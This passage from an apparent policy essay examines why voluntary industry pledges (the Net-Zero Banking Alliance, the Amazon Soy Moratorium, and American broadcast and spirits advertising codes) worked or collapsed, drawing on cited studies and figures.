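A bank's own offices produce few emissions, so its climate pledges are mainly about "financed emissions", those of the companies it funds. From April 2021, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to bring these to net zero by 2050. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) describes the alliance's rules as among the strictest of any climate initiative for banks. Within 18 months of joining, a bank had to set its first targets to meet by 2030, starting with the sectors where it could make the most difference. Within three years it needed targets for all or most of nine sectors, including coal, cement and transport, and within four years an outside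 party had to validate them.

Members also had to report their progress, and the alliance could remove a bank that didn't. It was much less clear what would happen to a bank that reported missing its targets. Some members resisted stricter rules from early on, and in 2022 American banks threatened to leave over a United Nations campaign's requirements for phasing out coal, oil and gas.

Goldman Sachs was the first of the six large American banks to leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, in December 2024, a month after the presidential election, according to Climate Home's *The world's biggest climate finance coalition is in crisis*. All six had left by early 2025. In April 2025 the alliance relaxed its commitment to limiting warming to 1.5°C (illuminem), and its new guidance gave banks more flexibility (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). Banks still kept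 leaving, and HSBC later became the first major British bank to do so.

In August the alliance proposed replacing membership with a "framework initiative", Reuters reported, but the October vote closed the alliance instead. Its guidance stayed online. UNEP FI, the United Nations body that hosted the alliance, says this guidance helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 targets for particular sectors. Those targets belong to the banks, so they did not lapse when banks left the alliance or when it closed.

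### Did members lend differently?

Sastry and colleagues had unusually good data from a European Central Bank register of nearly every bank loan to a company in the euro area. The register lists each loan's lender, borrower, amount and interest rate. Of the 331 banking groups in it, 34 had joined the alliance. These 34 were much larger than the rest, accounted for over 60% of lending, and lent a greater share of their money to mining, a category that includes oil and gas.

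The researchers added a third comparison to the usual two, between the sectors a member has targeted and its other sectors. Suppose that after joining, a member's lending falls by 6% in targeted sectors and by 2% elsewhere, a gap of 4 points. If a non-member has the same gap, joining made no difference. This method accounts for members shrinking or growing overall. In the most demanding version, the researchers compared members and non-members lending to the same company, so that a company's decision to borrow less would not be mistaken for a bank's decision to lend less.

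| What members might have done after joining | Estimated change relative to other banks | What the data rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lend less to existing borrowers in targeted sectors | None detected | A fall of more than 2.7% |
| Lend less to mining, oil and gas worldwide | None detected | A fall of more than 4% |
| Charge more in targeted sectors | 0.02 percentage points less | A rise of more than 0.05 points |
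| Charge more to mining, oil and gas companies | 0.24 percentage points more | A rise of more than 0.55 points |

The last row is weaker evidence than the others because members charged mining companies an average of 2.4% in 2018, so an extra 0.55 points would have been a substantial penalty. The results on lending are much more precise, and those on new business are consistent with them. After joining, members became 3 percentage points more likely to start lending to a company in a targeted sector and only 0.9 points more likely to stop.

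Companies whose main lender joined were no more likely to set a validated climate target, although banks often argue that they can do more good by keeping polluting customers and persuading them to change. The researchers also found no significant fall in verified emissions among the 844 borrowers covered by the European carbon market. Members did not speed up their funding of renewable power projects after joining.

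Members did gain from the pledge. After they joined, their MSCI environmental ratings rose by an average of 0.77 on a ten-point scale. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that companies earned better ratings by announcing emissions targets.

The study ends in 2023, only about two years after most members joined, and many loans last longer than that. It covers banks based in the euro area, not the American banks that left first, and it leaves out the bonds and shares that banks sell for oil companies. Other researchers have found lenders withdrawing from coal mining. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that results in this field depend heavily on how a study defines a polluting company, but they used the sectors that the banks themselves chose, which seems the fairest test of whether banks did what they promised.

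If membership did not restrict lending, leaving saved a bank little money on loans. S in the earlier model was then close to zero, and A, the cost of political and legal attacks, more likely explains the exits. Hartanto and colleagues provide some evidence for this in a study of 102 listed banks, which found that after several of the exits, share prices fell at the banks that stayed. This is consistent with investors worrying that the remaining members would attract more of the attacks.

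### What banks have done since

Most banks did not immediately rewrite their policies after leaving the alliance. The TPI Centre, a research group at the London School of Economics, scores 36 large banks on dozens of climate measures. In October 2025 it found that 95% of the scores had not changed in a year, although the banks that did change their policies had weakened them (e-mc2.gr's *No major banks have yet committed to stop funding new oil, gas*). The average bank met only 18% of the measures, so there was little to weaken. Peyton (2025), in *Green Hushing in the Financial Sector*, raises the possibility that banks were cutting back what they said about their climate work more than the work itself.

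The evidence of retreat was stronger a year later. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026* (2026) concludes that the banks had reduced their ambition overall in the past three years and some had cancelled commitments, targets and policies. None of the banks it assessed over that period set a new 2030 target in 2026.

It is hard to attribute all of the decline in target-setting to the exits, because target-setting peaked in 2022 and 2023, before Goldman Sachs left. Some decline was also inevitable, because banks that joined in 2021 had already set their first 2030 targets, and few would set new ones with only four years left.

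Bank financing followed a similar pattern. Eight campaign groups found that 65 large banks provided $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, 8% more than in 2024, according to TerraDaily's *Banks ramped up fossil fuel investment in 2025*. JPMorgan Chase, one of the banks that had left, increased its total by 12.5%. Sustainability Online's *Major banks financing fossil fuels more than sustainable energy, says Reclaim Finance* (2026) reports that the 65 banks also slightly increased their funding for sustainable energy, but fossil fuels still received significantly more. These totals don't show what effect the exits had, because banks that never joined may have increased their fossil fuel funding by a similar percentage.

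### Did the alliance's end matter?

Judging by the evidence on loans, ending the pledge probably did little harm to the climate. Members lent much as other banks did, and because the pledge had not changed their lending, its end gave them no new freedom to lend. This may even have done some good if it stopped investors and rating agencies from rewarding banks for membership alone.

Defenders of such pledges can reply that if the alliance persuaded all banks that oil lending was risky, members and non-members would have changed together, and the study's comparison between them would have missed the effect. The 20% fall in both groups is consistent with this, but also with falling demand for loans. Similarly, the companies without targets in Dietz and Hastreiter's research may have caught up on basic climate management by copying those with targets.

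Pledges may also help bring about laws. Transition Pathway Initiative's *Upcoming webinar* (2026) notes that after many banks set net-zero commitments, policymakers in some countries required banks to manage climate risks and disclose financed emissions. Governments can more easily require a calculation that large banks already know how to do. But governments had their own climate goals and might have passed the same rules without the pledges. A pledge can also delay a law, as in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, where an industry restrains itself just enough to avoid regulation.

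The European loan register could settle whether membership limited banks' lending to oil companies. Researchers could repeat the comparison for the years after October 2025, when the closure ended every remaining bank's membership at once. This would be a better test than the American exits, because each American bank chose when to leave and all of them faced a new government. If former members' lending to oil companies has risen since the closure relative to that of banks that never joined, membership had been limiting their lending. If the gap between the two groups has not changed, the original finding stands.

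Researchers could test the alliance's wider influence by comparing countries where its members dominated lending with similar countries where few banks had joined. Comparing members with non-members would miss this influence again. If the alliance had been supporting laws and expectations, then after it closed, the countries where members dominated should see more banks stop publishing financed emissions, more borrowers drop their climate targets and more governments loosen disclosure rules. These effects would be harder to measure than lending, because there are few countries to compare and elections also change their policies.

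## What happened to the promises to stop deforestation?

Unlike the banks' climate alliance, one promise about forests clearly changed what companies did. From 2006, the traders that buy about 90% of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon refused soy from newly cleared land, and farmers almost stopped clearing forest to plant soy. The traders left the pact around the start of 2026, when the state of Mato Grosso began denying tax breaks to companies in the pact. Larger groups of companies made broader promises to end deforestation by 2020, but those failed without government opposition.

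### The promises for 2020

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, a trade body of about 400 retailers and manufacturers, promised to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. It focused on soy, palm oil, beef, and paper and pulp. Because the target was net, new trees could make up for felled ones, although a young plantation stores less carbon and shelters fewer species than an old rainforest.

Four years later, governments, companies and campaign groups endorsed the New York Declaration on Forests at a United Nations summit. They aimed to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and end it by 2030. They also backed the companies' goal of removing deforestation from farm products by 2020. The declaration was not legally binding, and Brazil did not sign it.

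Forest loss rose instead of falling. The declaration's 2019 progress assessment found that the world lost an average of 26.1 million hectares of tree cover a year from 2014 to 2018, 43% more than in 2001 to 2013. Tree cover loss includes fires and timber harvests, so it overstates permanent deforestation, but the figures were far from the promised halving. In 2021 the declaration's supporters renewed it with goals for 2030, and more than 100 governments promised in Glasgow to halt and reverse forest loss by that year. The Consumer Goods Forum replaced its goal with a coalition of about 20 companies, and many individual companies set new deadlines of 2025 or 2030.

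The 2010 promise was hard to enforce because the forum had made it on behalf of all its members. No single company had promised a particular result, so none could be shown to have failed. Most members also bought soy or palm oil through several layers of traders and processors and did not know which farms it came from.

Since 2014 the research group Global Canopy has tracked promises by the companies with the most influence over tropical deforestation in its Forest 500 assessments. In 2020 about two in five of the 350 companies had no deforestation commitment for any product, and by 2023 the share was about three in ten. The assessors also found companies that had postponed a 2020 deadline or deleted a commitment, much as JBS later left its Brazilian deforestation goal out of a report. The total number of companies with commitments can grow even when some drop theirs. If 60 companies in 100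 have a commitment, and five drop theirs while 15 others adopt one, the total rises to 70.

### How the soy pact worked

The Amazon Soy Moratorium, which covered one crop in one region, began after a Greenpeace campaign nearly set off a boycott of Amazon soy by large buyers, especially in Europe, according to *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). The traders first agreed to it as a temporary measure and renewed it for short periods. In 2016 all parties extended it indefinitely, to last until Brazil's wider forest protections were good enough to replace it (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*).

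The traders agreed not to buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land that farmers had cleared after a cut-off date. A joint working group of traders and campaigners used satellite images to find soy growing on land cleared after that date. All the traders shared a list of farms that broke the rule and had to stop buying from them. Independent auditors checked the traders' supplier lists every year, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur*.

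The rule applied to the whole property, which made it a strong deterrent. Suppose a farmer grows soy on 900 hectares of old fields, clears another 100 hectares, and makes a profit of $300 a hectare each year. Planting the new field would bring in $30,000 a year but put $270,000 of existing profit at risk. If traders rejected only the soy from the new field, the farmer could plant it without risking the existing profit.

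The traders shared one system, so none of them had to pay for its own, and a farmer turned away by one could not simply sell to another. Farmers could still expand onto land cleared before the cut-off date, most of it cattle pasture, and the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the pact.

The members weakened the pact once, by moving its original cut-off date of July 2006 to 22 July 2008. They later made this change to match Brazil's revised Forest Code, the law on how much forest landowners must keep, and it made land cleared between the two dates acceptable. Rausch and colleagues oppose a newer proposal to move the date to 2020, because farmers might then clear forest in the hope of another amnesty. The earlier change gives farmers some reason to expect one.

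### How much forest it saved

In a 2015 article in *Science*, Gibbs and colleagues compared satellite maps of deforestation with maps of soy fields. In the two years before the pact, farmers had cleared forest for nearly 30% of new soy land in the Amazon. By 2014, that share had fallen to about 1%. In the Cerrado, a neighbouring savanna that the pact did not cover, farmers still cleared native vegetation for 11 to 23% of new soy land each year.

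These figures show that traders and farmers followed the rule, but not how much forest it saved. A soy farmer can buy an old pasture, and the rancher who sold it can clear forest somewhere else. The government was also enforcing its own laws more strictly in those years.

Heilmayr and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the pact's effect from these other changes. They measured all deforestation, whatever the land was later used for, and compared land suitable for soy with unsuitable land, in the Amazon and in the Cerrado, before and after 2006. This is the same kind of three-way comparison used in the study of European bank loans. A general crackdown in the Amazon would affect both kinds of land there, so comparing them would largely cancel out its effect.

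The pact prevented an estimated 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first ten years, give or take 9,000. That reduced deforestation by 35% in the areas at risk from soy. Some of the benefit came on land that had never grown soy, because people who clear forest to sell the land get less for it if the next owner can't sell soy to the main traders.

The estimate may be somewhat too high. If the pact pushed some farmers into the Cerrado, it increased clearing in the region the researchers used for comparison, which would exaggerate the pact's effect in the Amazon. Rausch and colleagues accept that the pact may have displaced some clearing there. Heilmayr and colleagues also concluded that the pact relied on public property registers and government satellite monitoring, so traders could not necessarily have achieved the same result alone.

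The press often cites a larger figure. The Associated Press reported that deforestation fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities that the pact monitored, but this comparison doesn't separate the pact's effect from everything else that changed. The farm lobby submitted a study to the Supreme Court as evidence that the pact had not reduced deforestation at all, but experts interviewed for Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) disputed the study's method. The 35% estimate seems the best available, and even its lower end, 9,000 square kilometres, is a much clearer effect than researchers have found for the banks' alliance.

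### What farmers and the competition authority objected to

The Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their land and lets them apply to clear the rest. Sá Pessoa (2026) explains in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* that the pact forbade even this legal clearing. A farmer who legally cleared 200 of 1,000 hectares in 2012 and planted soy there had broken no law but could not sell to the companies that bought nine tenths of the region's crop. No legislature had voted for that rule, and nobody compensated the farmer. State lawmakers in Mato Grosso said the pact hurt the state's economy and treated such farmers unfairly.

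Rausch and colleagues examined how much farmers had lost under the pact. They found that landowners had legally cleared about 739,000 hectares of land suitable for soy after 2008, mostly on properties that grow no soy. Existing soy farms contained only about 60,000 hectares of forest that their owners could still legally clear, equal to less than 1% of the Amazon's soy area. The same farms already had 1.7 million hectares of land eligible for soy expansion. Average prices paid to farmers were no lower in areas under the pact than in nearby areas outside it.

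WWF-Switzerland funded this research, and the Brazilian branches of WWF and Greenpeace, which helped run the pact, had filed arguments for it in court. The figures are still persuasive evidence that the pact cost the average soy farmer little. But anyone who owns part of those 739,000 hectares will get lower offers for it, because a buyer can't sell soy from that land to the main traders.

The competition authority, CADE, objected for a different reason, calling the pact "anticompetitive" in 2025 (de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner, 2026, *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*). Competition law normally prevents rival buyers from agreeing which suppliers to reject, so that a supplier who gets a bad deal from one buyer can go to another. The soy traders had deliberately removed that option. They had also shared information about suppliers, which rivals can use to coordinate prices.

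The finding on prices is evidence against a price-fixing cartel, but it doesn't settle whether the traders unlawfully excluded farmers. Their defence has to be that the environmental benefit was impossible without joint action. If one trader had refused the soy alone, a rival would have bought it and the forest would still have been cleared. This seems right, but it means that the joint action that made the pact work also attracted the competition case. A promise that each trader keeps separately is legally safer but probably saves much less forest.

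Officials have used competition law against other joint environmental promises. American lawmakers accused the banks' alliance of breaking it. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emission standards than the federal government wanted. The department closed the case the next year without charges. Such an investigation can still discourage other companies from making voluntary promises, because doing so could lead to years of legal costs.

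de Oliveira and colleagues object that attacking private cooperation tells companies that protecting the environment is only the state's job. Their point is strongest when the state is doing that job badly. CADE could answer that an industry shouldn't get to decide for itself when a good cause justifies a joint boycott. An authority could meet both concerns by reviewing such a pact in advance and approving it only if farmers could appeal against their listing and traders shared no information about prices.

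### Mato Grosso puts a price on the pledge

Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law in 2024 that denied tax incentives and public land to companies whose buying rules were stricter than environmental law. Paulo Araújo, the politician who proposed it, wanted companies in pacts with such rules to face legal consequences, according to a petition against the law, *Inicial ADI 7774* (2025).

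Several left-wing parties and ABIOVE, the traders' association, challenged the law in the Supreme Court (STF), Richter (2026) reports in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*. Justice Flávio Dino first suspended the law, but on 28 April 2025 he allowed its main restriction to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the STF's *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT* (2025). In November 2025 he halted related cases across the country, including CADE's, until the full court could rule.

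That gave the traders temporary relief from the competition case but not from the tax law. By 29 December, ABIOVE and about two thirds of the participating companies had disappeared from the pact's website, according to Milling MEA's *Brazilian soy traders move to exit Amazon soy moratorium, raising deforestation concerns*. A week later, on 5 January, the state's governor announced that they were leaving. ABIOVE confirmed only that it had "initiated talks" to exit, according to Alberta Farmer Express' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact*.

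Lucas Beber, the head of the state's soy farmers' association, told the Associated Press that companies in the pact received about 4 billion reais ($743.5 million) a year in tax incentives. The figure may be too high, since Beber opposed the pact and had reason to emphasise the amount. In the earlier model, this money is part of A, the cost that opponents impose on a company for keeping its pledge. Apart from the tax breaks, the traders probably saved little by leaving, since they had expanded in the Amazon while the pact was in force. But A was a large, certain, yearly cost, while the loss from angry customers was only a possibility.

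The state could break the pledge cheaply, according to a rough calculation. Rausch and colleagues predict that ending the pact will add 745 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over ten years. If Beber's figure is right, keeping the pact would have cost the traders about $7.4 billion over that time, or $10 for each tonne avoided. That is far below recent prices in the European Union's carbon market, so it would have been a good deal for the world. But the traders would have paid the full cost and received almost none of the benefit.

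Mato Grosso argued that its law did not ban any pact. According to Dino's summary in *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*, the state said it could set conditions for its own incentives and wanted to help poorer towns in the Amazon use their land. A state has to choose whom to subsidise, but for a trader with thin margins, losing a tax break that every rival receives has the same effect as a fine. ABIOVE said in January that individual companies could stay in the pact and give up the tax break. By July no company was still on the list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

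### The court's compromise

After sending the dispute to mediation in March, the Supreme Court ruled on 12 August 2026 that the pact was constitutional and that states could deny tax breaks to companies that joined it. Dino, whose opinion prevailed, called this an "idea of balance", in which companies may buy soy from whomever they like and the state may decide whom to support. Macia (2026), in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com "ideia de equilíbrio"*, reports that the court's president, Edson Fachin, would have struck down the restrictions on tax breaks because he thought a state should not use its tax system to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires. Three other judges thought that CADE, not the court, should decide whether the pact was valid.

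The majority also ordered CADE to close its cases against the pact, so traders could now revive it with much less fear of a cartel fine, but they would still lose the tax breaks. The traders had left while CADE's case was on hold and the tax law was about to take effect, which suggests that the tax breaks mattered more to them than the risk of a fine. ABIOVE welcomed the decision but referred to the pact in the past tense, Sá Pessoa noted, and the soy farmers' association promised to fight any agreement that recreated it.

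Before the ruling, the United States had given Brazil a reason to reconsider the tax laws. In June 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in a decision that supports a 25% tariff on Brazil, according to Rausch and colleagues. It reasoned that punishing companies for avoiding deforestation gives Brazilian producers an unfair advantage. The United States competes with Brazil to sell soy, so it had its own interest in the decision. Exporters throughout Brazil bear the cost of a tariff, but Mato Grosso's politicians answer only to voters in their state.

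### After the traders left

ABIOVE said its members would keep their conservation commitments individually, according to Feed & Grain's *A major Brazilian soy trading group exits Amazon deforestation pact*. ABIOVE also told DW that it would continue to follow the Forest Code. These promises differ because a trader that follows only the Forest Code can buy soy from land that farmers cleared legally last year, a purchase the pact prohibited. A trader with its own stricter policy can refuse that soy, but the farmer can now look for a less demanding buyer.

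Campaigners in the Soy Moratorium's governing body named 15 companies that had left, including Cargill, Bunge and Cofco. In Greenpeace's *Comunicado conjunto de organizações da sociedade civil sobre a Moratória da Soja* (2026), they said leaving was a business decision that no law required, and urged food companies and retailers to demand that suppliers keep to the old criteria. Similar pressure created the pact in 2006, but it is harder to apply now because each buyer would have to check its own suppliers without the shared list.

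Forecasts of the damage vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Rausch and colleagues expect 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, give or take about 0.67 million. Rajão and colleagues estimate that 13 million hectares are at risk, which is the area farmers might want to clear rather than the area they will clear. The campaigners blur this difference when they warn that ending the pact could lead to the deforestation of up to 9.2 million hectares.

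So far, total deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon has fallen. The region lost about 3,300 square kilometres of forest between August 2025 and July 2026, the least in any year since records began in 1988 (Ritchie, *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record*, 2026). Brazil's space agency, INPE, measured a fall of 41.8% from the previous year (*Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia*, 2026).

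This doesn't show that the pact had become unnecessary. Only about seven of those twelve months came after the traders left, and farmers often take more than a season to turn forest into a soy field. Stricter government enforcement could also hide an increase caused by soy. The forecast of 1.4 million hectares averages 1,400 square kilometres a year, which would raise the latest total by about 40%. The national total alone can't reveal that increase, but researchers could look for it by repeating Heilmayr and colleagues' comparison of land suitable and unsuitable for soy over the next few years.

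The pact would matter most if government enforcement weakened. Traders had refused soy from newly cleared land whoever was president, and breaking their rule had lasting consequences, while the Forest Code lets many offenders comply later. Rausch and colleagues report that as many as a quarter of soy properties have illegal deforestation, so better enforcement of the code, the industry's preferred alternative, would help a great deal. But it depends on governments, and the pact was useful because their policies kept changing.

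### Where the European law stands

The European Union has turned a similar promise into law. Its deforestation regulation, adopted in 2023, bars companies from selling soy, beef, palm oil, cocoa, coffee, rubber and wood in the EU if the goods were produced on land deforested after 31 December 2020. Importers must identify the plots where the goods were produced. The ban applies even if the clearing was legal in the country of origin. Brazilian farmers object to this, as they did under the pact.

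The law was due to apply from the end of 2024, but the EU has postponed it twice. The timetable adopted in December 2025 set start dates of 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies and 30 June 2027 for the smallest. The EU also reduced the paperwork for companies further down the supply chain. Companies can't withdraw from a law as the traders withdrew from their pact, but they can lobby to delay or weaken it. Rainforest Action Network blames agribusiness lobbying for these changes.

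Even in full force, the law would replace only part of the moratorium. It accepts soy from land cleared between 2008 and 2020, and it covers only what companies sell in Europe. A trader can comply by sending soy from old fields to Europe and soy from newly cleared land to China, the largest buyer of Brazilian soy. Under the moratorium, the trader could not buy soy from newly cleared land at all.

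## What happened when advertisers relaxed their own codes?

The soy traders left their pact when a state government made it expensive to stay, but American distillers dropped their pledge in 1996 while the president was urging them to keep it. They had kept spirits adverts off the radio since 1936 and off television since 1948. After they lifted the ban, broadcasters kept turning the adverts down. This was the main reason spirits adverts took about five years to reach cable channels in large numbers and about fifteen to get onto the big broadcast networks.

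### How an advertising code works

A trade association normally writes the code, rules on complaints about it and votes on any changes. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) ran a code for American television from 1952. Any station could subscribe, and by 1978 over 65% of commercial stations had, as the federal judge Harold Greene noted in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters* (1982). The NAB's staff monitored subscribers, and its directors could suspend a station if a formal hearing found that it had broken the code. A suspended station lost the right to display a "seal of good practice".

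Stations had less to fear from losing the seal, which few viewers would have missed, than from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants the licences they need to operate. Broadcast Law Blog's *Will You Drink to That* (2007) explains that most applicants simply promised the FCC that they would follow the voluntary NAB code. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'We'll be right back, after these many words'*, NAB officials said that stations avoided flagrant breaches because the FCC could consider them when a licence came up for renewal.

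The Distilled Spirits Council of the United States (DISCUS), the distillers' trade association, has no such licence to threaten. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices for Beverage Alcohol Advertising and Marketing* (2021) provides for a Code Review Board, on which member companies judge complaints about adverts. The board can ask a company to change or withdraw an advert but can't fine anyone. DISCUS's *Code of Responsible Practices* (2023) also provides for an outside advisory board and audits of where adverts have appeared.

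### The end of the broadcasters' code

The NAB code limited network affiliates to 9½ minutes of commercials an hour in prime time and 16 minutes at other times. In 1979 the US Justice Department sued, arguing that the limits restricted the supply of advertising time and so raised its price.

An invented example shows why both sides could claim to be right. Suppose the networks can sell 12 minutes an hour at $150,000 a minute, or 9½ minutes at $200,000. The shorter schedule brings in $1.9 million instead of $1.8 million. But any one network could earn more by selling a few extra minutes at the higher price, so the limit holds only if they all agree to it. Viewers benefit from that agreement because they see fewer adverts, but advertisers pay more per minute.

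In March 1982 Judge Greene struck down only the rule that stopped companies from advertising two products in a commercial shorter than a minute. Under that rule, a company with two products to promote had to buy 60 seconds even if it needed only 30. He left the code's limits on advertising time for a trial, because it wasn't clear that they were holding advertising down. Stations also had to satisfy the FCC, and they might have lost viewers if they had run more commercials.

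The NAB settled in July, before the trial could take place. Greene approved the settlement that November in *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters* (1982). It barred the NAB for ten years from setting or even suggesting limits on advertising time, though each station could still set its own. A campaign group, Action for Children's Television, asked Greene to keep the limits that protected children. He sympathised, but ruled that only Congress could exempt a worthy agreement from competition law. Congress set limits by law in 1990, restricting commercials during children's programmes to 10½ minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

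The NAB gave up more than the government had asked for. The Justice Department had challenged only rules about the quantity, placement and format of commercials, according to its *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982). But the NAB also dropped its bans on adverts for liquor, firearms and contraceptives, The Christian Science Monitor reported. In January 1983 its executive committee recommended closing the office that oversaw what remained of its code, according to the newspaper's *Commercials unlimited*.

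It is hard to tell how much extra advertising followed. NZPA's *U.S. removes restriction on adverts* reported that the networks said the settlement would have no immediate effect, but by April 1982 ABC and then CBS had already added commercial slots in prime time, though NBC had not. The Los Angeles Times' *TV networks load up on commercials* (2014) gives much later figures from the ratings company Nielsen. Average advertising time on broadcast networks rose from 13 minutes 25 seconds an hour in 2009 to 14 minutes 15 seconds in 2013, and on cable it rose from 14 minutes 27 seconds to 15 minutes 38 seconds.

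The 2013 broadcast figure is 50% above the old prime-time limit. But Nielsen's averages are for a typical hour of television, and outside prime time the code had allowed 16 minutes, more than any of these figures. Broadcasters had also faced three decades of competition from cable between the settlement and 2013. The early moves by ABC and CBS are better evidence that the code had held advertising down, though only in prime time and at two networks.

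### Seagram breaks ranks

The end of the NAB code removed one of two barriers to spirits adverts, but the distillers' own ban remained. A television station in Worcester, Massachusetts, and a radio station in Chicago began advertising vodka, but public complaints cut short a campaign on Boston radio. Most broadcasters kept following the NAB's old liquor rule or ran spirits adverts only late at night.

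The distillers had adopted their radio ban to placate people angry about the repeal of Prohibition. By the 1990s, the ban was costing them more. Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998) reports that annual spirits sales in the United States fell from about 200 million cases in 1979 to 135 million in 1996, while brewers and winemakers advertised freely on television. Spirits' share of the alcohol market fell from 44% in 1970 to 29% in 1995.

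In the autumn of 1995, executives at Seagram, one of the world's largest distillers, wrote a 27-page plan for abandoning the industry's voluntary ban on television advertising. They chose to start quietly on cable or local stations instead of announcing the change. In June 1996, a station in Corpus Christi, Texas, ran a commercial for Seagram's Crown Royal whisky. Domecq Importers had already broken the ban by advertising a brandy on Spanish-language television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Those adverts had caused much less fuss.

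Regulators and rivals found a well-known whisky harder to ignore. The companies behind Baileys and Jägermeister soon started looking for airtime too. The remaining distillers were now giving up television advertising while competitors used it, so the ban put them at a greater disadvantage and gave them less protection. On 7 November 1996, DISCUS's policy board, whose eight members represented about 90% of spirits sales, voted unanimously to end the ban. Fred Meister, the association's president, said there would be no "floods" of liquor adverts, according to the Roanoke Times' *Liquor Makers Repeal Ad Ban* (1996).

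### Politicians objected but could not restore the ban

Two days later President Clinton told the distillers to "get back on the ban" in his *Radio Address of the President to the Nation* (The White House, 1996). Trent Lott, the Republican Senate leader, called the decision "a big mistake". Joseph Kennedy II, a Democratic congressman, had already proposed a bill to turn the ban into law, but it stalled. Alaska, ten other states and Puerto Rico asked the FCC to prohibit the adverts.

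In April 1997 Clinton asked the FCC to study how liquor adverts would affect children, but no rule followed. When reporters asked why beer adverts were any better, he answered that the country should start from "no backsliding" (*Remarks on the Advertising of Distilled Liquor and an Exchange With Reporters*, 1997). That July the FCC's commissioners split two to two on whether to investigate, which blocked the proposal for the year. The two opponents doubted that the FCC had authority over the social effects of advertising and noted that the FTC was already investigating. But the FTC's head of consumer protection had said it would be "hard to make the case" for treating liquor differently from beer and wine.

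The distillers also had less reason than before to fear a new law. In May 1996, six months before their vote, the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's restrictions on advertising liquor prices, a ruling that made it harder for any government to ban truthful adverts. An industry gains little by restraining itself to prevent a law that courts would probably strike down. The timing fits that explanation, but falling sales also gave the distillers a strong motive.

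### Why the networks went on refusing

ABC, CBS and Fox said they would not carry the distillers' adverts. NBC also kept them off its network but let its station managers decide for themselves. ESPN, MTV and other large cable channels refused too. The broadcasters had become gatekeepers, able to withhold the airtime distillers needed whatever the distillers' own code allowed. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that by April 1998 Seagram's adverts had appeared in 51 local television markets but not on any of the four big networks.

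Black Entertainment Television was one of the few cable networks to accept the adverts. Robert Johnson, whose company ran it, suspected that the networks that refused them wanted to please the FCC. The FCC's chairman, Reed Hundt, opposed the adverts and was deciding whether broadcasters should pay for new digital channels. This may explain some of the refusals in 1996, but the FCC gave the channels away in April 1997 and the networks still refused the adverts for years afterwards.

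The networks' reliance on beer advertising is a more convincing explanation. In 2000 brewers spent roughly $700 million on television advertising and distillers about $20 million, according to Radio World. The networks feared that liquor adverts would provoke Congress into restricting alcohol advertising in general. Even a 3% yearly chance of losing the brewers' spending would have cost television an expected $21 million a year, more than distillers were paying.

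Distillers spent so little on television partly because the networks refused their adverts. If distillers had moved half of their total advertising budget of $377 million to television, the networks could have accepted a 27% chance of losing their beer advertising and still expected to gain revenue overall. The networks must therefore have thought the political danger was substantial or expected little new money from distillers.

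### NBC tries and gives up

All the networks shared the danger to beer advertising, but the first to accept liquor adverts would keep the extra revenue. NBC went first in December 2001, with a Smirnoff advert during *Saturday Night Live*. It had agreed a cautious plan with Diageo, Smirnoff's owner. The News Media & The Law's *NBC halts liquor ad plan* (2002) reports that for four months Diageo would run only messages about responsible drinking. Diageo could then advertise its drinks late at night, as long as at least every fifth advert carried such a message. CBS News reported that NBC set 19 conditions in all.

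Within weeks of NBC's decision to run liquor commercials, two members of the House of Representatives threatened hearings and a ban, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Lawmakers denounce NBC's decision on liquor advertising* (2002). The commerce committees of both houses later asked NBC to reconsider or explain itself at hearings, according to an NBC statement quoted in the Reporters Committee's *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*. NBC dropped the plan on 20 March 2002, before it had shown any adverts for the drinks themselves.

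Congress had not needed to pass a law. MediaPost's *Liquor Ads On Network* reported that hearings would probably also have covered beer and wine adverts, which brought in more than $1 billion a year. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group, wanted stricter standards for all alcohol adverts.

NBC also had trouble with its affiliates, as ten in large markets replaced the responsible-drinking messages with local adverts. Jon Mandel, who bought airtime for Diageo, called this "exceedingly hypocritical" in TVWeek's *Liquor ad decision under fire* (2002), because most of those stations had run Diageo's ordinary liquor adverts when they were paid directly. He was not neutral, but if he was right, these stations' objections had little to do with protecting children.

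### The growth on cable

The distillers turned to cable because the networks would not run their adverts. The Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, a research centre then at Georgetown University, counted the distillers' cable adverts in *Alcohol Advertising on Television, 2001-2004* (2005).

| On cable networks | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Spirits adverts | 645 | 37,328 |
| Spending on spirits adverts | $1.5 million | $53.6 million |
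| Beer adverts | 38,810 | 82,559 |
| Spending on beer adverts | $137 million | $211 million |

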